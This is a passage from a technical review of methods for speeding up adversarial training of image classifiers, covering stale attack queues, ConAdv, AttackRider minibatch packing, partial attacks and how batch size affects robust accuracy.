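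The maximum speedup is 1 + a/u, so a plateau near five implies that the attack took only about four times as long as the trainer's work. This is plausible, because attack passes can skip the weight gradients and the trainer also has to fetch batches and save weights. Johnson and Rim's timings of another small MNIST network give a ratio of 3.9, since eight attack steps would add 21.2 seconds to an epoch whose other work takes 5.4 seconds. But four workers should then have been enough to keep the trainer busy, so the workers probably lost some time, perhaps while sharing memory or loading data.

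The total speedup of 26 comes from both the queue and a shorter attack. The original MNIST code by Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps and took about four hours. Reducing the attack to eight steps made training about five times as fast, and the queue contributed another factor of just over five, which brought the time down to nine minutes.

Only the shorter attack reduced the total computation. Eight GPUs running for nine minutes use 1.2 GPU-hours, whereas the same eight-step training on one GPU would use roughly 0.8. The queue therefore shortened the elapsed training time but used about 50% more GPU time.

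### A delay of one update

*Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to ImageNet with the smallest possible delay. It used adversarial examples to raise accuracy on unaltered images, which tends to fall when batches become very large, rather than to make the model robust.

Their attack takes one step, so ordinary training on attacked images needs two gradient computations in sequence. Adding processors can shorten both but can't remove the sequence, which makes each update take about twice as long as in standard training. Their method, ConAdv, attacks the next batch while it updates the weights on the current one:

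$$\hat{x}_i(\theta_{t-1}) = x_i + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta_{t-1},\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θₜ₋₁ denotes the weights before the latest update, and α is the step size. When update t begins, the attacked images are already available. Each update uses both the original and the attacked images, with separate batch normalisation statistics for each.

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on Google TPUs. The table compares standard training, training that runs the attack and update in sequence, and ConAdv. Accuracy is measured on unaltered images.

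| Batch size | Standard | In sequence | ConAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 76.6%, 1,194 s | 77.4%, 1,657 s | 77.4%, 1,277 s |
| 32K | 76.6%, 622 s | 77.3%, 1,191 s | 77.3%, 677 s |
| 64K | 75.3%, no time given | 76.2%, 592 s | 76.2%, 227 s |
| 96K | 74.3%, no time given | 75.3%, no time given | 75.3%, no time given |

The delay had no measurable effect on this kind of accuracy. ConAdv matched the sequential version to a tenth of a point at all seven batch sizes tested, from 1K to 96K. That is surprisingly close, since repeated runs of one method often differ by that much. At 96K, ConAdv scored one point above standard training. Adding automatic data augmentation raised the result to 76.2%, above the 75.9% target set by MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed.

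The time of 227 seconds at 64K is probably a mistake or comes from a different hardware setup. Doubling the batch from 32K to 64K should at best halve the time, from 677 seconds to about 339, but the reported time is a third of the earlier one. It would also make the overlapped version 2.6 times as fast as the sequential one. Overlapping two jobs on the same hardware can at most double the speed, because the combined run lasts at least as long as the longer job. A time of 339 seconds would give a speedup of 1.75, almost the same as the 1.76 at 32K.

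The results of a separate throughput test are just within this limit. With a batch of 2K spread over a large TPU system, the sequential version processed 36.1 images per millisecond, ConAdv processed 71.3, and standard training processed 75.7. Liu and colleagues designed this test to represent a system with as many processors as the batch can use. With at least 64 images per processor core, the speedup was about 1.5. ConAdv does as much computation as the sequential version, so it needs spare processing capacity to save time.

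### How far the attack can drift

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the worst perturbation changes while the weights move. Let D be the distance between the most damaging permitted version of an image for the current weights and the one for weights τ updates old. Then

$$D \;\le\; \frac{c}{\mu}\,\tau\,\eta M$$

Like the convergence proof for data-parallel training, this one assumes a dome-shaped loss, and μ measures how sharply the dome curves. Three steps lead to the bound:

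1. When the weights move by some distance, the input gradient changes by at most c times that distance, for some constant c.
2. On a dome with curvature μ, a change of size g in the gradient moves the peak by at most g/μ.
3. With learning rate η and weight gradients no longer than M, each update moves the weights by at most ηM, so τ updates move them by at most ητM.

The bound depends on the learning rate multiplied by the delay. If it predicts practice well, halving the learning rate would allow twice the delay, so the 32-update threshold would vary with the learning rate. A short cyclic schedule with a high peak rate would allow less delay in the middle of the run than near the end.

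Liu and colleagues use the bound to show that the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinks to a floor that rises with τ and with the error of the attack. Part of this floor comes from a simplification in the proof, which replaces the learning rate in the delay term with its largest permitted value, although the rate it prescribes for long runs shrinks as the number of updates grows. Keeping the smaller rate would make the effect of the delay fade in longer runs, leaving only the error of the attack.

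Real networks generally don't have this dome shape. The proof also covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a layerwise adaptive learning rate. The proof gives a reason to expect small delays to be safe, but we can't use it to predict how much delay a real network will tolerate.

### Why longer attacks need more staleness

The one-update delay does not carry over well to PGD. A worker that starts a K-step attack needs K pass-times to finish it, and the trainer can make only τ updates in that time if the staleness is to stay at τ. If every pass takes one unit of time, the time per update is at least

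$$\max\!\left(1,\; \frac{K}{\tau}\right)$$

Sequential training takes K + 1 units per update. For PGD-10, a delay of one update therefore limits the speedup to 1.1, a delay of five limits it to 5.5, and the full speedup of 11 requires a delay of at least ten. ConAdv could nearly double its speed with a delay of one only because its attack has a single step.

The shorter attack on MNIST therefore saved computation and also lowered the staleness needed to keep the trainer fully busy. Eight-step attacks require a staleness of at least eight, plus any time in the queue, which leaves plenty of room below 32, the highest value that Bhat and colleagues found to be safe. Under the same assumptions, the original 40-step attack would need a staleness of at least 40, which is already above that value. A worker could reduce the problem by loading newer weights between attack steps, so that at least the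 last steps target a recent model.

### Evidence beyond MNIST

No published experiment appears to have measured the robustness of a model trained with overlapping attacks and updates on a dataset larger than MNIST. The ImageNet results for ConAdv cover only unaltered images, and a model can score well on those with no resistance to PGD. ConAdv's robustness is also uncertain because it uses a one-step attack, and single-step training can end in catastrophic overfitting even with fresh attacks.

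Adversarial examples can remain strong as the model changes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, generated adversarial images against models saved at the end of each of the three previous epochs, then tested the images on the current model. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks kept more than 93% of their strength, whether measured by errors or by loss. Three epochs usually contain hundreds of updates or more, far beyond the staleness at which training failed on MNIST.

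The two results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues tested old attacks on a model that had trained on fresh ones, whereas with the queue, the model trains only on old attacks and can adapt to them specifically. Training on old attacks may therefore not work, even if they are still strong against a model trained on fresh ones. Zheng and colleagues' method, ATTA, starts from an old perturbation but takes at least one new attack step with the current weights before each update. This shortens the attack, but the update still has to wait for it. On CIFAR-10, ATTA reached robustness comparable to standard PGD training in about 2 hours instead of 33.

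Staleness probably does the most harm early in training. Zheng and colleagues report that weights change drastically at first, which makes early perturbations useless later, so ATTA periodically discards the ones it has saved. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) found that a fully trained CIFAR-10 model handled attacks generated in the first epochs almost as well as unaltered images. A lab could start with fresh attacks and let the queue grow once the weights change more slowly, though neither paper tested this schedule.

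Other kinds of training use similar delays. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights instead of the images before computing the gradient, so it also needs two gradients in sequence. *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization For Fast and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) overlaps them by computing the perturbation from the previous weights, and states that the delay must stay small. *SAMPa* (2024) instead computes one of the gradients at an auxiliary set of weights, so both can run in parallel.

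Reinforcement learning for language models has a closer equivalent of the queue, in which some GPUs generate text while others train on it. *Motif 3* (2026) records which version of the weights produced each sample and discards any sample more than one update old. This approach would suit adversarial training too, because it limits staleness directly, whereas a cap on queue size doesn't account for the time spent on the attack or the age of the saved weights. *Motif 3* also reweights old samples by how likely the current model is to produce them. That correction has no obvious counterpart for adversarial examples, which come from a search rather than from the model's probabilities.

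Zhan and colleagues ran the closest test of staleness on larger image datasets, attacking several minibatches in a single call and then updating on them one at a time. In standard PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using examples up to five updates old changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one percentage point. With PGD-10, a staleness of five updates would let a queue reach about half of its maximum speedup.

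## Can one GPU attack several minibatches at once?

A minibatch is the set of examples used for one weight update. When the model is small and the hardware fast, attacking six minibatches together can take about as long as attacking one. Zhan and colleagues cut a PGD-10 run on CIFAR-10 from 162 minutes to 47 this way, with no measurable loss of robust accuracy. However, they spread minibatches of 128 images over four GPUs, and their measurements suggest that the method would have saved little or no time on a single GPU with minibatches of that size.

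### Why a small model leaves a GPU idle

A GPU runs a network as a long sequence of kernels, small routines that each carry out an operation such as a convolution. The CPU launches each kernel, which causes a short delay. Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *PyGraph*, put the delay at 5 to 10 microseconds per launch, and Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, measured about 2.1 microseconds on an H100. These delays usually don't matter, because the CPU can queue later kernels while the GPU works on an earlier one. But when the kernels are too short, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives and spends much of its time waiting, as Horace He (2022) explains in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*.

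Launching a kernel takes the same time whether it processes 32 images or 320. Allocating memory and synchronising devices also add a fixed amount of time. The time for an attack pass therefore stays nearly constant while the number of images is small, and grows only when the arithmetic takes longer than these fixed steps. *Kernel machines that adapt to GPUs for effective large batch training* (2018) shows the same pattern in ordinary training.

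Horace He suggests doubling the batch size and timing the program again. If the time rises by only about 10%, fixed overhead probably takes up most of it. The test isn't conclusive, because a larger batch can also let the GPU do more arithmetic for each number it reads from memory.

### Overhead throughput

Zhan and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measurement. They define the overhead throughput, O*, as the largest number of minibatches that one attack can process while fixed costs still dominate its running time. In simplified form, an attack on n minibatches takes

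$$T(n) \approx T_{\text{fixed}} \times \max\!\left(1,\; \frac{n}{O^*}\right)$$

To find O*, a lab runs the whole K-step attack on dummy images, increases their number in regular increments and plots the running time. O* is the point where the time starts to rise faster. Dummy images work because the network does the same arithmetic on any image of a given size. Two people reading the same plot could choose slightly different points.

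Zhan and colleagues report these values for PGD-10 with minibatches of 128 images:

| Network | Four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | One RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million weights) | 6.0 (768 images) | 1.0 (128 images) |
| WideResNet-34-10 (46 million weights) | 3.0 (384 images) | 0.125 (16 images) |

The four-GPU server differs from the RTX 4090 machine mainly in its number of GPUs, although the paper describes the server as powerful and the RTX 4090 as weak. The server's cards belong to the same generation as the RTX 4090 and have similar peak speeds. On the server, each GPU gets only 32 of the 128 images in a minibatch, and the program has to divide every minibatch and collect the results.

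Splitting the work this way seems to have been inefficient. The unpacked ResNet-18 run took about 0.019 seconds per pass on four GPUs. Wong and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, which also used 128 images per minibatch, took about 0.034 seconds per pass with mixed precision on one RTX 2080 Ti, a card two generations older. The four newer GPUs were therefore less than twice as fast as the single older one. Much of the idle capacity probably came from spreading small minibatches over too many GPUs, so packing might give smaller speedups over a better-organised baseline.

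### The AttackRider algorithm

Zhan and colleagues call their method AttackRider. With standard PGD training and six minibatches of 128 images, it works as follows:

1. Read six minibatches, or 768 images.
2. Attack all 768 images in one call, using the current weights.
3. Shuffle the attacked images.
4. Divide them into six minibatches of 128.
5. Update the weights six times, once on each minibatch, then return to step 1.

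An epoch of CIFAR-10 still has 391 updates, but the program calls the attack only 66 times. It divides each group of 768 attacked images into minibatches of the original size, because a single update on all 768 lowered robustness. The drawback is that the adversarial images in the last minibatch are five updates out of date when the model trains on them.

A packed attack needs enough memory for six times as many images. In FP16, the program should also sum the loss over the images rather than average it, because averaging over more images makes underflow more likely.

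### Predicted and measured speedup

Let T_a be the time for one attack call, T_u the time for one update, and b the number of minibatches in a call. Without packing, b minibatches take b(T_a + T_u). With packing, the program calls the attack once and still makes b updates, so they take T_a + bT_u. Writing σ for the ratio T_a/T_u gives

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{b\,(T_a + T_u)}{T_a + b\,T_u} = \frac{b\,(\sigma + 1)}{\sigma + b}$$

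This holds as long as the packed attack stays within the overhead throughput. PGD-10 makes ten attack passes for each update pass, so Zhan and colleagues set σ = 10. With b = 6, the predicted speedup is 6 × 11/16 = 4.13, and the measured speedup was 3.42.

The estimate of σ explains the difference. Training took 162, 92, 70, 58, 52 and 47 minutes with one to six minibatches per call. The formula 24 + 138/b, where b is the number of minibatches per call, matches all six times to within about a minute, so an attack call took roughly constant time up to six minibatches, as expected from the overhead throughput of 6.0. But the attack took only about 5.8 times as long as the update, because both include fixed costs that a count of passes leaves out. Packing doesn't shorten the updates, which take about half of the 47 minutes that remain with six minibatches per call.

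The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and six minibatches per call. N-FGSM is a single-step method with a noisier random start, and TDAT is a more recent single-step method.

| Method | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup | Minutes, before and after | AutoAttack accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 4.13 | 3.42 | 162, 47 | 46.72%, 46.77% |
| TRADES | 3.27 | 2.86 | 185, 65 | 48.72%, 48.82% |
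| N-FGSM | 1.71 | 1.50 | 36, 24 | 43.60%, 43.29% |
| TDAT | 1.38 | 1.40 | 58, 42 | 46.81%, 46.51% |

Robust accuracy barely changed. Against PGD-10, it stayed between 46.75% and 46.95% with two to six minibatches, with no downward trend. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 84.76% to 83.99%. Zhan and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test images, so all these accuracies are probably slightly high, but this affects runs with and without packing alike.

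Packing saves both time and GPU-hours, while a queue that spreads attacks over extra GPUs saves only time. The four GPUs used a total of 10.8 GPU-hours for the original PGD-10 run and 3.1 for the packed run.

The results on other data were less consistent. On CIFAR-100, packing made PGD-10 training 3.48 times as fast but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.62% to 23.92%. On Jannis, a tabular dataset, six minibatches per call gave a speedup of 2.56, compared with the predicted 4.13. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was almost unchanged, at 55.02% compared with 55.14%.

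### Single-step methods gain less

As with a queue, the speedup cannot exceed σ + 1, no matter how many minibatches share a call. Counting passes gives a limit of 11 for PGD-10, 2 for N-FGSM and 1.5 for TDAT. TDAT's limit is lower because each update processes both the original and the attacked images.

Packing therefore reduces the speed advantage of single-step training. PGD-10 took 4.5 times as long as N-FGSM without packing, but only about twice as long when both used it. Packed PGD-10 took 47 minutes, compared with 58 for unpacked TDAT, and had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack. Packed TDAT took 42 minutes, only five less than packed PGD-10. On similar hardware, a lab could use a ten-step attack and avoid most of the risk of catastrophic overfitting for little extra time.

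### Attacking only part of each minibatch

Another way to reduce the computation is to attack fewer images. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on "boundary" images, which the model classifies correctly until an attack changes them. These made up about 28% of the images in the main TRADES experiment and received the full ten attack steps. Images that the model was likely to classify correctly even under attack received two steps, and images it already got wrong received none. BulletTrain uses the model's class probabilities to predict which images need a full attack, so it doesn't have to attack them first.

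Training a WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES on a single GPU took 44.78 hours. BulletTrain made this 2.2 times as fast, close to the factor of 2.3 expected from the number of attack steps. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.35% with BulletTrain, compared with 56.61% for ordinary TRADES.

BulletTrain slowed training of a ResNet-18 on the four-GPU server. Zhan and colleagues measured 213 minutes with it and 185 without it for TRADES, and 173 with it and 162 without it for PGD. It saved no time because, by the formula for T(n), attacking 0.3 of a minibatch takes the same fixed time as attacking all of it when O* is 6. The smaller attack would take about 30% as long as the full one if O* were 0.125, as it is for a WideResNet-34-10 on one RTX 4090. The extra minutes on the server probably came from the separate, shorter attack on the remaining images, which adds its own fixed time.

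Fixed costs can also reduce savings in larger models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that its method took 12.7% less computing time per step on a language model with 3 billion weights. The saving estimated from operation counts was larger, and the paper attributes the difference to costs such as kernel launches and synchronisation.

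AttackRider can also pack these partial attacks. If the program attacks a fraction F of each minibatch and wants e minibatches' worth of images in each call, it reads

$$b = \lceil e/F \rceil$$

minibatches, where the brackets mean rounding up. With F = 0.3 and e = 2, that is seven minibatches. Shuffling matters much more here than in ordinary PGD training, because it spreads the attacked images evenly among the updates. Without it, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.50% to 43.52% for the TRADES version of BulletTrain, but only from 46.77% to 46.54% for PGD.

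Packing made the TRADES version of BulletTrain 3.45 times as fast, but without packing it was slower than ordinary TRADES. With packing it took 62 minutes, only three minutes less than packed TRADES, and its robust accuracy was slightly lower. For PGD, packed BulletTrain took 58 minutes to reach 45.01% robust accuracy, while packed PGD took 47 minutes to reach 46.77%.

A different partial attack did save some time. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Dynamic Batch-level Attack Control*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2023) attack a random share of each minibatch and increase that share during training. They had already proposed reading five minibatches per call, which took 51 minutes on the same server. AttackRider sets the number of minibatches per call based on the overhead throughput and the share of images under attack. It averaged 8.6 minibatches and cut the time to 41 minutes. Accuracy under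 AutoAttack was 46.15%, about half a percentage point below packed PGD.

### Other ways to use the idle time

Packing spreads the fixed costs over more images, while CUDA Graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's GPUs, can reduce those costs directly. They record a sequence of kernels once and replay it with a single launch. A PGD attack should suit this approach because it repeats the same pass on inputs of the same size, but the gain varies. Spector and colleagues found that CUDA Graphs lowered the launch cost on an H100 only from 2.1 to 1.3 microseconds per kernel. Ghosh and colleagues tested 416 graphs from 183 applications and found that 143 of them made the program slower, mainly because it had to copy new data into fixed memory locations before each replay.

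CUDA Graphs and packing reduce some of the same GPU idle time. In *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026), running time was nearly flat over a wide range of batch sizes without CUDA Graphs, but grew with batch size once CUDA Graphs had removed much of the launch delay. An attack that uses CUDA Graphs would probably leave the GPU idle less, so packing would speed it up less. The *AttackRider* code requires PyTorch 1.13, which predates the PyTorch 2 compiler that can apply CUDA Graphs automatically. Current software might therefore give a faster baseline and a smaller speedup from packing.

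A lab that needs many training runs can also run several on one GPU. Robroek, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and Tözün (2022), in *An Analysis of Collocation on GPUs for Deep Learning Training*, tested this with ordinary training on an A100. Running small models side by side completed up to four times as much training in the same time, although each run took longer. Large models gained little or ran out of memory. Sharing a GPU between runs with different random seeds or settings uses idle capacity without making adversarial examples stale. On a four-GPU server, giving each GPU its own run would also avoid splitting small minibatches.

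### Where packing gains little

Zhan and colleagues did not design AttackRider for large vision or language models, whose arithmetic already keeps the GPUs busy. Larger images also keep the GPUs busier. Tiny-ImageNet's 64×64 images take about four times as much computation as CIFAR-10's, and the overhead throughput of a ResNet-18 on the four GPUs fell from 6.0 to 2.0. Packing two minibatches made PGD-10 training only 1.49 times as fast, cutting the training time from 340 minutes to 228.

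Image size also limits one of the paper's intended uses, training small models for phones on powerful cloud GPUs. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, had an overhead throughput above 2 on the four-GPU server with 32×32 images. With 224×224 images, a common size in real applications, the throughput fell below 2, so even two full minibatches could not be packed together without adding time.

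Large minibatches also leave less idle capacity. The four GPUs can attack 768 images within the fixed time, which is six minibatches of 128 but only one and a half of 512. Labs with plenty of training data, including images from generative models, often prefer large minibatches, and a single minibatch of 768 or more images would already fill the GPUs during the attack.

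## Does a larger batch lower robustness?

Large batches keep GPUs busy and reduce the number of gradient exchanges, but they can also produce a less robust model. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by 6.4 points when every other setting stayed the same. Raising the learning rate in proportion reduced the drop to 1.1 points. In other experiments, batches of 512 to 2,048 gave the most robust models.

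Some of the evidence comes from models with only ordinary training, and some from models with adversarial training. The results can differ because a model with ordinary training has little robustness to lose.

### Large batches in ordinary training

In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 2,048 images. They used no adversarial examples, kept the training conditions the same, and trained until the loss fell to 0.001. They then attacked the trained networks with FGSM at perturbation limits of 0.01 and 0.02 (about 2.6/255 and 5.1/255).

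| Batch size | Unaltered images | FGSM, limit 0.01 | FGSM, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.68% | 42.70% | 30.38% |
| 64 | 77.32% | 44.76% | 32.59% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 39.09% | 25.20% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 25.08% | 12.94% |
| 2,048 | 77.31% | 16.31% | 3.77% |

Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, while accuracy under attack fell steeply above a batch size of 64. All the networks classified every training image correctly, so stopping training too early does not explain the drop. For a second CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack at the larger limit fell from 38% to 16% as the batch grew from 256 to 2,048. On MNIST, accuracy under a stronger attack fell from 53% to 19% between batches of 64 and 2,048. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 also became less robust, but the published results for batches of 256 and 512 are almost identical in every column, so one row may be a copying error.

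FGSM is a weak test of such models. Yao and colleagues report that using a ten-step attack made no difference to their batch-size results. But on another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, accuracy fell from 15.25% under a one-step attack to 4.46% under a ten-step attack. The experiments show that large batches made these networks easier to fool with a one-step attack, but none of the networks had the robustness that adversarial training aims for.

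The answer also depends on the type of attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied attackers who cannot see the target model's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples on substitute models and sends them to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many altered versions of an image and uses its outputs to choose the next alteration. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs. They varied the batch size from 32 to 2,048 and kept all other settings fixed, including a learning rate of 0.1. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the query attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries.

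Larger batches helped against transfer attacks in Zimmer and Karame's tests of ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. When every network trained on the full dataset, the ensembles had almost no resistance until the batch size reached 2,048, where robust accuracy was 26%. When each network trained on its own share of the data, robust accuracy reached 64% at that batch size. Zimmer and Karame call the second arrangement distributed training, but it isn't data parallelism, because the networks remain separate models.

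Larger batches did not help against query attacks. Robust accuracy stayed about the same for ensembles trained on the full dataset and fell for those trained on divided data. Lowering the learning rate had similar effects. At a batch size of 128, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised a single network's robust accuracy from 0% to 48% under the transfer attack but lowered it from 26% to 13% under the query attack.

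The gain against transfer attacks may partly reflect the choice of substitutes. All ten substitute models used the default settings, including a batch size of 128, so a target trained with a batch size of 2,048 differed from them more than a default target did. An attacker who trained substitutes with large batches might do better.

Changing these settings also can't replace adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings and found one that gave a single network 51% robust accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. An adversarially trained network reached 69% and 68%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images.

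One experiment suggests that adversarial training may work better with very large batches than ordinary training does. Yao and colleagues trained their small CIFAR-10 network with a batch of 50,000, the entire training set. Ordinary training reached 55.23% test accuracy, and adversarial training reached 71.16%. At a batch size of 8,000, the two accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. Yao and colleagues caution that the result needs more extensive tests. These accuracies are for unaltered images, so they don't show whether the larger batch lowered robustness.

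### The adversarial training experiments

Pang and colleagues tested batches of 64 to 512 in adversarial training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, went up to 1,024 on the same dataset. Xie and Yuille and Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared batch sizes on ImageNet, and Zhan and colleagues made one such comparison for AttackRider. The experiments differ in almost every setting:

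| Paper | Network and data | Training attack | Epochs | Test attack | Learning rate for larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 110 | PGD-10 | Tested both fixed and scaled |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD-4 or FGSM | 30 | AutoAttack | Unclear for the uncorrected runs |
| Zhan and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | About 120 | AutoAttack | Unclear |
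| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 200, or 400 with extra images | AutoAttack's two PGD attacks and MultiTargeted | Scaled above a batch of 256 |
| Xie and Yuille | ResNet-152, ImageNet | PGD-30 | 110 | PGD-2000 with random target labels | Not stated |

All five papers kept the number of epochs the same as the batch grew, so a larger batch meant fewer weight updates. This comparison is relevant to a lab that wants to save time, but it doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of fewer updates.

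### When only the batch changes

Pang and colleagues give the clearest evidence, because they tested each batch size with both a fixed and a scaled learning rate. The fixed rate was 0.1. The scaled rate followed the linear scaling rule, which changes the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so it was 0.1 for a batch of 128, 0.2 for 256 and 0.4 for 512. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-10.

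| Batch size | ResNet-18, fixed rate | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WideResNet, fixed rate | WideResNet, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | 53.58% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

At a batch size of 512, scaling the learning rate recovered 83% of the lost robustness for the WideResNet and 92% for the ResNet-18, leaving losses of 1.1 and 0.2 points. The WideResNet, the larger network, was more sensitive to an unscaled rate and lost 3.7 points from a single doubling of the batch.

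A batch of 64 was also one to two points worse than one of 128, even with a lower learning rate, so a smaller batch does not always make the model more robust. Differences of about a point call for some caution, though. With a scaled learning rate, the ResNet-18 did better at 512 than at 256, which is hard to explain as a trend and may reflect variation between runs.

When the batch size for the WideResNet rose from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 86.07% to 86.29%, while robust accuracy fell by 6.4 points. A lab that checks only accuracy on unaltered images after enlarging the batch could miss the loss of robustness.

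When Zhang, Lu and colleagues raised the batch size for PGD training on ImageNet from 512 to 3,072 without their layerwise learning-rate correction, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 37.46% to 30.98%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 62.70% to 57.09%. With FGSM training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.18% to 32.16%. These figures are averages over three runs. The paper puts the variation in robust accuracy at about 0.5 points for its distributed PGD training and 1.5 for FGSM, so chance can't explain the drops.

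With the correction, the PGD model recovered to 36.04% and the FGSM model to 36.02%. The layerwise rule may not account for the whole recovery, because the corrected runs also used a different optimiser and Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried several initial learning rates for them. But the recovery shows that a batch of 3,072 does not have to lower robustness by six points.

Outdated attacks, another possible cause of lower robustness, can't explain the loss that Zhan and colleagues found when they changed AttackRider's update schedule. They replaced its six weight updates per attack with a single update on all 768 images, so every adversarial example targeted the current weights, but accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 46.77% to 42.58%.

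The drop of 4.2 points fits the results of Pang and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 lost 2.9 points when the batch grew fourfold at a fixed learning rate. The description of AttackRider's undivided update mentions no change in the learning rate, so it too may have used a larger batch with everything else unchanged. If so, a higher learning rate might recover much of the drop.

That would be worth testing because weight updates take about half of AttackRider's 47-minute run. An attack on 768 images takes about as long as one on 128. If the same is true of updates, undivided updates would cut the total to about 27 minutes.

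### When larger batches do as well or better

Gowal and colleagues scaled the learning rate differently, keeping it at 0.1 up to a batch size of 256 and raising it in proportion to batch size above that, to 0.2 for 512 and 0.4 for 1,024. They tested each batch size on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images labeled by a separate classifier. The table shows their results beside those of Xie and Yuille, who trained on ImageNet with a much larger perturbation limit of 16/255.

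| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with extra images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.80% | 56.71% | – |
| 256 | 50.74% | 57.57% | – |
| 512 | 51.68% | 57.75% | 42.0% |
| 1,024 | 50.60% | 58.41% | 43.1% |
| 2,048 | – | – | 43.3% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 42.2% |
| 8,192 | – | – | 41.9% |

The columns use different attacks and can't be compared with one another. Within each column, however, the smallest batch is never the best.

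On CIFAR-10 alone, a batch of 512 gave robust accuracy 0.88 points higher than the default of 128. Gowal and colleagues trained the default model ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the gain is nearly four times the usual variation between runs. The comparison slightly favours the larger batch, because its score comes from the better of two runs, chosen on a validation set, while the default score is an average. Choosing the better run would typically add about a tenth of a point, which is too little to explain the gain. A batch of 1,024 gave about the same robust accuracy as the default.

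With the extra images, robust accuracy rose with each increase in batch size up to 1,024, the largest tested, so the best size could be larger still. Smaller batches may have done worse because they made too many updates. In the same setting, doubling the number of epochs at a batch size of 1,024, which also increases the number of updates, lowered robust accuracy by 1.43 points. Gowal and colleagues' other choices may also have suited a batch size of 1,024, which was their default for this setting.

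Comparisons with earlier work also suggest that extra data makes large batches less risky. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network with TRADES and a batch of 1,024, and it reached 59.45% robust accuracy. A 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, who introduced the extra images, scored 59.47% under the same attacks with a batch size that Pang and colleagues list as 256. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a batch of 1,536 with the same network and extra images and reached 58.35% under AutoAttack, about a point below the Carmon model. Their method included the layerwise correction, and the recipes differ in other ways, so batch size may not explain the gap.

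The ImageNet results of Xie and Yuille cover the widest range of batch sizes. Batches of 1,024 and 2,048 beat their default of 4,096 by about one point, while 512 and 8,192 were slightly worse than the default. They appear to have trained one model per batch size, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The small size of the differences is more informative, because a batch of 8,192 scored 41.9% with one-sixteenth as many weight updates as a batch of 512, which scored 42.0%.

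Other settings affected robustness more than batch size did in the same experiments. Training with five attack steps instead of 30 lowered robustness by 4.4 points, three times the difference between the best and worst batch sizes. Replacing the ResNet-152 with the deeper ResNet-200 raised it by 1.6 points.

The lower score at 512 may be due mostly to noisy batch normalisation statistics rather than to weight updates. Xie and Yuille usually used 128 GPUs. If the 512 run also used all of them, each GPU computed its statistics from only four images, so the statistics would have been very noisy. A lab with fewer GPUs would not have this problem at the same total batch size, because each GPU would process more images.

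### Why the results differ

The two ImageNet papers report very different results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues lost 6.5 points when they made the batch six times larger, while Xie and Yuille lost almost nothing when they made it 16 times larger. Too few updates may have contributed to the larger loss, but other differences, such as the learning rate, the network or the strength of the training attack, probably mattered as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained for 30 epochs and Xie and Yuille for 110, but the number of updates did not differ greatly, at about 12,500 with a batch of 3,072 and about 17,200 with a batch of 8,192.

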